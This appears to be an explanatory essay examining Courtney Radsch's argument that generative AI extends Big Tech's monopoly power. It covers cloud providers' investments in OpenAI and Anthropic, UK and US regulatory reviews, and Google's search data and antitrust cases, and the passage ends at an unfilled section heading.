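# Courtney Radsch's argument that generative AI extends Big Tech monopoly power

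## What Radsch argues and the anti-monopoly tradition behind it

Courtney Radsch is a journalist and scholar who directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington. She joined in June 2023, and her first task was to research the markets for news, according to the institute's *Open Markets Announces Dr. Courtney C. Radsch as Director* (2023). Since then she has argued more broadly that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, extends the power of Big Tech, the companies that already dominated the internet: Google (owned by Alphabet), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple.

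Most generative AI products run on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. Production has several layers, or stages: chips, cloud services, the models themselves, and the products that reach users. Cloud providers rent out computing capacity, and the three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Economists call one firm's control of several layers vertical integration. Much of Radsch's argument is about what a vertically integrated firm can do to companies that work in only one layer.

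Radsch's shortest statement of the argument is *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late* (2024), an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. In January 2025, she and two colleagues, Max von Thun and Michelle Nie, published *AI and Market Concentration*, a policy brief for the Open Markets Institute. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) develops the part of the argument about data. The institute had already set out its own position in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), a report by its executive director, Barry Lynn, with von Thun and Karina Montoya. Radsch contributed to that report but was not an author, so its figures and proposals are the institute's rather than hers.

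### How power carries over from old markets

Radsch starts with the data, compute and talent that a company needs to build an advanced AI system. Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run models. Big Tech already has a great deal of all three. Iyer (2023), in *The AI Supply Chain*, reported the institute's estimate that Google, Amazon and Microsoft controlled over two-thirds of a worldwide cloud market with $600 billion in annual revenue. Big Tech firms also have vast stores of data, and Radsch points out that they have the money to fight copyright lawsuits and to promise to cover business customers against such claims. A startup that cannot make that promise is a riskier supplier, even if its model is just as good.

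The first companies to train large models also gained an advantage by copying vast amounts of material from the web, while latecomers now have trouble getting usable data. This closely fits the definition of an entry barrier, which is a cost or obstacle that newcomers face and established firms do not, or no longer do.

These advantages are not misconduct, but Radsch also accuses the incumbents of self-preferencing (favoring one's own products on a service that rivals depend on) and tying (making access to one product conditional on taking another). A cloud provider that also develops models could, for example, keep scarce chips for its own model, or rent them only to customers who buy that model. It might also notice early which of its cloud customers are growing fast. Price (2023), in *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business*, summarized the 2023 report's argument that control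 of "upstream" infrastructure lets the giants spot potential rivals and suppress them.

In this way a firm could carry market power, the ability to set prices or terms without losing business to rivals, from an old market into a new one. As Radsch puts it, "Dominance secured in one market becomes an input into dominance in another." She thinks antitrust law handles this badly. Courts begin by defining a market, such as general search, and then ask whether a firm dominates it and how to restore competition there. They may do all of this and still leave untouched the data the firm gathered in that market, which keeps improving its AI products. Radsch uses the term "layered data power" for the advantage a firm gains by combining several kinds of data and controlling how data flows.

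Radsch puts data first among the three inputs. In the 2024 article, she reasons that compute and talent matter in many industries, while generative AI inherently works by predicting from data. That makes data distinctive of AI but does not make it the scarcest input, since things other industries also use, such as chips or electricity, can still be the bottleneck. The 2026 paper gives a better reason. Infrastructure alone does not explain why a firm stays ahead once its product is in use, but the firm might stay ahead because it sees its users' prompts, clicks and search queries and its rivals never do.

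Critics doubt that data is much of a barrier to entry. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), by Abbott and Marar, calls such worries overstated. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) lists ways around a data shortage, including open datasets, licensed collections, synthetic data (which AI models generate) and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model bases its answer on current documents fetched when the user asks a question. Radsch answers that these substitutes still depend on access to data. Good synthetic data comes from good models, which first needed large amounts of real data, and RAG works only if the developer can get fresh, reliable documents.

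### Concentration, incumbency and exclusion

Radsch's argument contains three claims that are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that a few firms supply most of what AI needs, that these firms are the Big Tech incumbents, and that they hold their position by excluding rivals, not by offering something better.

Market shares can settle whether each layer of the AI supply chain is concentrated, and the answer may differ between layers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, describes compute, data and skills as strongly concentrated but sees real competition among foundation models. According to the 2023 report, Nvidia had a near monopoly in designing chips for training large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 90 percent of its market. Both companies are outside Big Tech. Amazon, Google and Meta have been developing their own chips, which suggests that they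 too feel dependent on others at this layer.

Whether the old incumbents are in control depends on which firms one counts, and the lists change. In the 2023 report, the incumbents were the five Big Tech firms. Radsch's 2026 paper names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI as dominant. The Open Markets Institute's current program, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, lists Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no older monopoly to build on. If they are dominant now, generative AI has let newcomers into the top group, which complicates the argument that old power carries over. Radsch could answer that if the newcomers depend on Big Tech for cloud services and money, their success may add to its power. In 2024 she wrote of Big Tech firms and their "partners", putting the word in quotation marks.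 Whether the newcomers' success does add to Big Tech's power depends on the terms of the partnership deals.

Exclusion is the hardest of the three to show. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolization, does not forbid a firm to be large, so market shares alone do not prove exclusion. According to *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, the firm's conduct must be reasonably capable of creating, enlarging or prolonging monopoly power by impairing rivals' opportunities. It must also either bring consumers no benefit, be unnecessary for the claimed benefit, or do harm out of proportion to that benefit.

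Concentration can also arise without misconduct. Korinek and Vipra point to economies of scale and scope in AI: costs fall as a firm serves more customers or makes more related products. Training a large model is a huge upfront expense, and the firm with the most customers can spread it the furthest without doing anything to its rivals. Radsch gives a fairly similar account of publishing in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). She traces the hold of Google and Microsoft over publishers to lock-in, unequal access to data and scale, and adds that none of it requires bad intent. She may well be right, but these factors give a court applying Section 2 less basis for finding a violation than an exclusive contract would.

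### The New Brandeisians

The anti-monopoly tradition that Lynn has spent two decades reviving treats concentration as a public problem even before anyone has proved misconduct. Lynn is a former business journalist who has written three books on monopoly, beginning with *End of the Line* in 2005. The British magazine *Prospect* called him the founding father of the "New Brandeisian" movement, according to the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, who argued in the early twentieth century that great concentrations of private economic power endanger self-government. Lynn made a similar case in testimony to the Senate, saying that American democracy assumes a rough equality of independence and opportunity because that equality emboldens citizens to speak freely and work together.

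By the late twentieth century, American antitrust had taken a different approach. Under the consumer welfare standard, courts and agencies judge conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, especially on price, output and quality. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* describes how, in the 1990s, antitrust dealt with economic competition while the Federal Communications Commission handled concerns about too few owners of newspapers and television stations. That division leaves out much of what matters to someone who, like Radsch, comes to the subject of monopoly from journalism.

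Lina Khan, then a law student who had earlier worked with Lynn, attacked the standard in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2017. Amazon was a hard case because its prices were low. Khan argued that a platform can gain power while keeping prices low when investors reward it for growth over profit and when it also runs services that its competitors need. Radsch cites the article in her 2026 paper. It is relevant to her argument because many of the products that bring Google and Meta their data are free to users, so a test based mainly on price has little to measure.

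The anti-monopoly movement takes its remedies from railroad regulation. A farmer with only one line nearby had to accept its terms, and a railroad could favor one shipper and ruin another through the rates it charged. Progressive Era reformers relied on the common-carrier obligation, a duty to treat all customers fairly. Buck recounts in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* that this duty survived in weaker form even when Congress deregulated the railroads in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Autocracy, Automatic*, Lynn (2023) proposed the same kind of non-discrimination rule for Google, Facebook and Amazon. The institute now wants to apply the lessons of railroads, telecommunications and utilities to AI.

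Defenders of the consumer welfare standard object that all this punishes size and neglects efficiency. A firm may be large because it is cheaper or better, and breaking it up could cost the public more than it saves. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, warns that using antitrust to pursue labor rights, environmental aims and protection for small businesses would politicize the law, raise costs and hinder innovation. Others object to the timing. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Khan said of the platforms of the Web 2.0 era that "we don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI." Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, take the remark as a sign that enforcers were rushing to act when they should have been re-examining their assumptions about data.

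Open Markets can answer the efficiency objection on its own terms. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, the Open Markets Institute (2025) argued that dominant firms innovate less than startups, which would make keeping markets open the efficient policy. On timing, von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, concede that the tech giants have not yet fully entrenched their power in AI, and they see this as the reason to move early. Evidence on entry, prices and new products can help settle both of these factual disputes. But falling prices would not refute Lynn's political argument if the harm lies in citizens' dependence on a few private gatekeepers. That argument does leave judges without an obvious stopping point, since almost any large company has some political weight, and this is where the Mercatus Center's worry about politicized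 law has the most force.

### From the tradition to the remedies

Merger control comes early in the institute's lists of proposals because stopping a merger is easier than undoing one. In the 2025 brief, von Thun, Radsch and Nie want authorities to use existing merger law, such as Section 7 of the Clayton Act in the United States, against partnerships as well as takeovers. The 2023 report goes further by proposing to reverse deals that gatekeepers have already made.

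Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids one firm to own two businesses whose interests conflict. A railroad that also sells coal has a reason to delay its competitors' coal, and barring it from selling coal is simpler than checking every shipment for unfair delays. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes versions for AI, such as keeping cloud companies out of the foundation model market or making Big Tech firms sell their cloud businesses. The 2025 brief also calls for divestitures, and for interoperability between foundation models so that they can work together.

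After separation, a few firms may still control something everyone needs, and the anti-monopoly tradition's remedy for that is utility regulation. The Open Markets Institute's 2025 report *Engineering the Cloud Commons* compares cloud computing to electricity. According to The Nation (2025), the plan would require cloud providers to offer fair and equal access at regulated rates under public oversight, and would require the big three to divest.

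The remedies require different proof. A legislature can regulate cloud services as a utility simply because few firms provide them, even if those firms gained their position fairly, while a monopolization suit needs evidence of exclusion. The cloud proposals also don't fully fit Radsch's emphasis on data. If data is the defining input, even a perfectly regulated cloud market would leave Google with its search queries and Meta with its users' posts. The 2023 report addresses this by treating data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as public in nature, with a public-interest regime to govern access. It is difficult to say how such a regime could open the records of billions of people to rival developers and still respect the privacy laws that the 2025 brief wants governments to enforce.

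## Cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both took billions of dollars from cloud providers and committed to spend billions renting those providers' computers. Radsch relies heavily on these deals to argue that newcomers can succeed and still add to Big Tech's power.

### Why developers rent their compute

According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), developers pay an upfront cost to train a model and a smaller fixed cost each time they fine-tune it for a particular use. Running the finished model, known as inference, costs comparatively little per answer. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of current models at close to $1 billion and expected it to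 reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) includes his forecast.

Developers accept large computing bills because of scaling laws, the regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its performance. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, leading labs increased the compute used to train their most advanced models about fourfold a year over 15 years. Spending roughly tripled each year, even though chips became cheaper.

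AI developers have to keep paying for compute, and the bill grows with the number of users, so even a low cost per answer can add up to a very large total. OpenAI has around one billion users, and in 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve them and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

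Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owns the most, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* These figures measure chip ownership, not cloud market share, and the five-company total includes Oracle, which is not one of the Big Tech firms.

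OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide, but renting had clearly not left OpenAI short of compute compared with Google DeepMind, even though Google owns more compute than anyone else.

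### The three partnerships

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft added a reported $750 million in October 2024. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, $2.75 billion in March 2024 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more.

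The FTC set these sums beside what the developers had reportedly promised to spend in return:

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

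On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic.

The FTC's report is the best source on the contracts. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to hand over internal documents, and its staff based the report on what they had received by that September. The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote "at least one partnership" without saying which one.

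All three partnerships give the cloud provider a financial interest in the developer's success. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits up to a reported cap of $92 billion. The cloud providers also take a share of the developers' revenue. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic pays for the compute and also gives the provider a share of the sale, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A cloud provider can therefore profit even when its customers prefer the partner's model to its own.

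Non-voting shares can still come with influence. Amazon may advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. It also has the right to hear first about any possible change of control, so it has time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent until July 2024. Some contracts limited how developers could sell their models. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

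The cloud providers also learned a lot from their partners. At least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models, and at least one saw the partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another received weekly data on its partner's revenue. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." The developers got engineering help, access to the cloud providers' business customers, and discounts on compute that were sometimes much larger than some advertised discounts.

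### How an investment returns as revenue

In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider called Stratus invests $1 billion in a developer called Quill for a tenth of its shares. Quill agrees to spend $800 million on Stratus's cloud over four years, so Stratus records $200 million a year in new cloud revenue. Stratus spends $480 million on chips, power and staff for this work, which leaves $320 million. It has in effect paid $680 million for a stake priced at $1 billion. If Quill fails after two years, Stratus has already collected $400 million and can rent the servers to someone else. A rival cloud provider cannot win that $800 million of business even by charging less.

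However, Stratus gains the $320 million only if Quill would otherwise have used another provider or the servers would have sat idle. If chips were scarce, Stratus could have rented the same servers to other customers, perhaps at a higher price. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had too little AI capacity to meet demand, so part of what they gave their partners was priority access to scarce computing capacity.

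FTC staff call this pattern "circular spending". At least one cloud provider had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and negotiated by separate teams, but internal documents suggest a closer link. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership, and another noted that it could resell or use any hardware its partner no longer needed.

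### Documented influence and conjectured harm

Radsch and her colleagues at Open Markets see such partnerships as a way to gain many of the benefits of a takeover without merger review, so in a 2025 brief they call for merger law to cover them. Radsch similarly argues that dominant firms use data licensing contracts to extend their control "without formal vertical integration". Another concern is that publishers who license their articles to OpenAI may be drawn into using Microsoft's cloud.

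Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft had used its potential leverage over critical inputs. The FTC found that the partnerships left open the possibility of a full takeover, although some companies were less receptive to the idea than others.

There is less evidence that the partnerships shut out other developers. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power but could not sign long contracts. Around that time, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. The partners' huge orders probably made the shortage worse. But a shortage can leave small customers without computing power even if the supplier does not intend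 to harm them. The FTC staff wrote only that a cloud provider "might consider" restricting its partner's rivals.

Two of the agency's commissioners thought even that went too far. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the contract terms but dismissed the section on possible effects as speculation. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions, and that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance. But he shared part of Radsch's concern, and wanted the agency to make sure that incumbents do not control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat.

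The claim about publishers is conjecture. The cloud commitments that the FTC describes bind OpenAI and Anthropic, not the companies that license content to them. Radsch reports that when Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google, it also became locked into using Google's Vertex AI cloud service. This is the closest parallel, but it shows only that a company can tie content licensing to cloud services, not that OpenAI and Microsoft have done so.

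### Why the UK did not treat the deals as mergers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at all three partnerships and concluded each time that it had no power to review the deal as a merger. It can do so only if one business has gained some control over the other, which means at least "material influence" over its commercial policy. The deal must also be big enough. When the CMA examined Amazon's partnership, either the target had to have more than £70 million in UK turnover or the two firms together had to supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the country. There is also a deadline of four months from the deal or from notice of the material facts, whichever comes later.

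Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to qualify for UK merger review. The CMA found in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), issued that September, that Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and that the two companies did not reach the 25 percent share threshold. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Less than two months later, Amazon announced a further $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review either, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

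The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019. It did not think the deal was worth investigating then, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for investigating the deal had passed. The CMA could then act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, meaning that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy and not just influence it.

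The authority had some reason to suspect this. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft beforehand. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow. Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of his dismissal. In March 2025, after a 15-month investigation, the authority concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not control. It relied particularly on recent contract changes, some announced only that January, that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute.

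None of these decisions cleared the partnerships on competition grounds. In Microsoft's case, the CMA said it was not ruling out competition concerns. This supports part of Open Markets' complaint, since an investor can gain influence over a startup that seems too small to review and keep that influence after the startup becomes important. But merger law can apply to unconventional deals. When Microsoft hired the core team of Inflection, another AI startup, and gained access to its intellectual property, the CMA decided this counted as a merger, according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had little presence in the UK.

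### Looser contracts and more suppliers

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has weakened considerably since the FTC finished its study. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centers. Microsoft remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products.

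That exclusivity ended on April 27, 2026, when the companies revised their agreement for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, it can sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft is still a major shareholder in OpenAI.

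Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had contracts with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and with Google Cloud. In February 2026 Amazon, a big investor in Anthropic, agreed to also invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI separately expanded a $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. AWS also became the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, so OpenAI entered a narrower exclusive arrangement with Amazon as it was leaving the one it had with Microsoft.

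Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, by contrast, was non-exclusive from the start, and both Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Anthropic now also rents computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops its own models.

A developer with several cloud suppliers can still find it hard to leave one of them. Amazon's Trainium chips need their own software and, at the time of the FTC's report, were available only through Amazon's cloud. A developer that built its systems around them would have to rewrite code to move. OpenAI was apparently still shifting its work to Azure 17 months after it first signed with Microsoft.

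One reading of these events is that the developers now play their suppliers against each other. Microsoft gave up long-held exclusive rights, and Amazon, which already owns part of Anthropic, is investing in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI itself insisted in October 2024 that its new investors not fund its rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI is effectively a Microsoft subsidiary.

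The developers may instead have swapped dependence on one firm for dependence on a small group. Epoch AI describes OpenAI and Anthropic as relying almost entirely on the five largest owners of compute. Those owners' share of the world's compute rose while the contracts were loosening. When OpenAI moves work from Microsoft to Amazon, the money stays within Big Tech. Amazon's stakes in both developers also raise a new concern, because Amazon has less to gain when one takes customers from the other. There is no evidence so far that Amazon has acted on this.

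The contract changes are a much better answer to the claim that a single investor controls OpenAI than to the claim that AI developers depend on a small group of cloud companies. The second claim underlies Open Markets' proposal to regulate cloud services as a utility. Still, a small group of suppliers can compete hard for customers this large, and the discounts in the FTC's documents suggest that they do. Smaller developers have less bargaining power. They may be able to get some of the large amount of AI compute that, according to Epoch AI, the top labs do not use, though those labs could take a much larger share within a few years.

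A developer could also buy its own hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google-designed TPU chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

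## Google Search, user data and licensed content

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Big Tech, while Google has its own and can offer its models to people who already use its search engine. Radsch therefore uses Google as her main example of an old monopoly strengthening a new business. Her argument concerns the data Google collects from its users and the material it takes or buys from others.

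### Layered data power

In her January 2026 working paper, Radsch sorts the data that goes into generative AI into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Role in Radsch's framework |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own data and its users' data | Search queries, uploaded videos, usage logs | The base for everything else, and usually closed to rivals |
| Licensed data | Reddit posts, publishers' articles | Improves models that already have a strong base |
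| Data scraped from the web | News sites, government datasets, open scientific papers | Open to many developers, but often under copyright |
| Synthetic data | AI outputs that developers reuse for training | Only as good as the model and data behind it |

A firm can benefit from each category of data in three ways, which Radsch calls dimensions. It can hold the data, such as an archive or years of search logs. It can control flows by deciding who else may use the data and on what terms. It can also get feedback, the new data that people create by using its products.

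YouTube, which Google owns, combines search, user data and licensed content. Users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, often with descriptions and transcripts. Google trains its models on this material but has told other companies that doing the same would violate YouTube's terms of service. A rival that licensed a large film archive elsewhere would still have no right to train on new YouTube uploads.

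Radsch distinguishes layered data power from economies of scale and from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join. Neither concept covers a firm's power to deny others access to data. This distinction helps regulators, who can change the terms of access without breaking up a company. Her framework can help them decide what to investigate, but not judge how serious the problem is, because Radsch does not estimate how much Google's models gain from its data or how much data a rival would need to catch up.

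### How search can improve Google's AI

Suppose someone asks Google why a dishwasher leaves a white film on glasses. The person opens the first result, comes back after a few seconds and then spends five minutes on the third. Google can infer that the third page was more helpful. Such signals from millions of searches help Google rank pages and can also help it test and fine-tune a model that answers questions.

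Google then uses a model to write an AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results. The person might stop there, ask another question or click on a source. Each reaction gives Google evidence about the quality of the answer. Google can use this evidence, which its rivals never see, to improve the next answer.

Radsch reports that more than 60 percent of Google searches included AI Overviews by the end of 2025, a figure from the marketing company Xponent21. Google also has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, so it can learn from people using its AI in many other settings.

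A loop like this does not always lead to dominance. Radsch draws on the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who studied when it does. Dominance is more likely when a service uses each person's searches to improve results for everyone and also uses that person's history to suit them better over time. A newcomer then starts with a worse product and no data about the customers it hopes to win. The advantage is smaller if people use several services at once or if additional data soon stops improving the product.

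Google Search clearly learns across users, and it can also learn from an individual's history. But users can try another search engine or a chatbot in seconds, so Google only partly meets these conditions.

### Whether publishers can refuse

Google also needs other people's writing, which it collects with a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their pages. It uses these pages for ordinary search results and has also used them in AI Overviews. Publishers that block the crawler risk disappearing from a search engine that, by Radsch's figure, has more than 85 percent of the market in many countries. If they allow it, they help Google write summaries that may leave readers with no reason to visit their sites. Radsch compares this to tying, because Google makes visibility in search conditional on supplying its AI.

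Publishers could already control the use of their content for AI training through Google-Extended, a worldwide setting, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. The setting did not let them leave AI Overviews and keep their ordinary search listings. Radsch says that site owners also feared Google would lower their rankings if they blocked its AI, since no rule prevented this. She compares them to publishers who did not adopt Accelerated Mobile Pages, Google's format for fast-loading pages, and fared worse in search results. The comparison makes the fear reasonable, but Radsch gives no example of Google demoting a site for blocking its AI.

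The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This required finding that Google had substantial and entrenched market power, but not that it had behaved anticompetitively. On June 3, 2026, the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of the fine-tuning of AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

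Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. It told the regulator that it expected to introduce some controls in June 2026 but would need the full nine months to let publishers opt out page by page. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

Radsch (2026) wrote in *UK Regulator Staunches Google’s AI Content Grab* that the order gives publishers "real control". Some publishers are less sure. In *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, they told Digiday that they could not predict how opting out would affect them, and that Google could group AI Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational search service, which would prevent them from opting out of only one.

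Even a perfect opt-out might not give a single publisher much bargaining power. If ten newspapers report the same election result and one opts out, Google can write its summary from the other nine, which may then get links and visitors that the tenth does not. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help* also raises this problem. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation has more bargaining power, but most newspapers would need to opt out together.

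The fear of demotion may be easier to address. Later in June, the CMA required Google to rank ordinary search results objectively and to share data with third-party services, according to Saran's *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (2026).

### The American search and ad tech cases

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search through exclusionary agreements, especially deals that made it the default search engine on other companies' products. Radsch's paper dates this ruling to 2025, but that was the year Mehta decided on remedies.

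In his remedies opinion of September 2, 2025, Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and required Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying companies such as Apple for placement.

Radsch incorrectly writes that the remedies "did not consider" how Google's illegal dominance in search helps it compete in AI. Mehta discussed generative AI at length, and wrote that the remedies proceedings had been as much about keeping Google from extending its search dominance to generative AI as about competition among search engines. His ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's chatbot app, Gemini, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to distribute Gemini on the condition that it distributes no rival chatbot.

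Elsewhere in the paper, Radsch makes the more defensible claim that the court did not "meaningfully address" Google's data advantage. Google keeps the data it has collected and can keep using searches to improve its AI. The data it must share may help competitors learn from patterns across users, but is unlikely to give them the history of a particular person who switches to their service. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch also complains that Mehta did not treat Google's crawling advantage as part of the same problem.

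Mehta also saw AI as a source of new competition for Google, which made him more cautious about remedies. A similar expectation helped Google in its other big antitrust case, over the technology that places advertisements on websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal district court in eastern Virginia, found that Google had an illegal monopoly in ad technology too, and that it had unlawfully tied AdX, its exchange for buying and selling ads, to DFP, the software publishers use to manage their ad space.

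The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both products. Brinkema refused in September 2026 and instead ordered six years of rules on Google's conduct. For example, Google must now let other ad exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she rejected a breakup partly because AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising. Brinkema acknowledged that AI had made less headway in ad tech than in search.

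These rulings suggest that AI can also help an incumbent in court, because judges who expect it to disrupt an old monopoly may order weaker remedies before it has done so. But Brinkema also thought a breakup would be too complex and that conduct rules could achieve the same result.

The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief". Lynn, Radsch's boss at Open Markets, considers both judges' decisions cowardly. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic, puts more of the blame on the enforcers. In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), he says they needed better engineering evidence to answer Google's claim that separating its systems would be nearly impossible. He points out that Google advertises Gemini's skill at rewriting code, which makes this claim harder to accept.

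Google is appealing in both the search and ad tech cases. It has asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the search verdict (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). State enforcers want the same court to stop Google from paying to be the default on phones (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October 2026, Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Publishers suing Google in New York want their trial to proceed without waiting for the ad tech appeal (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

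### The market for licensed content

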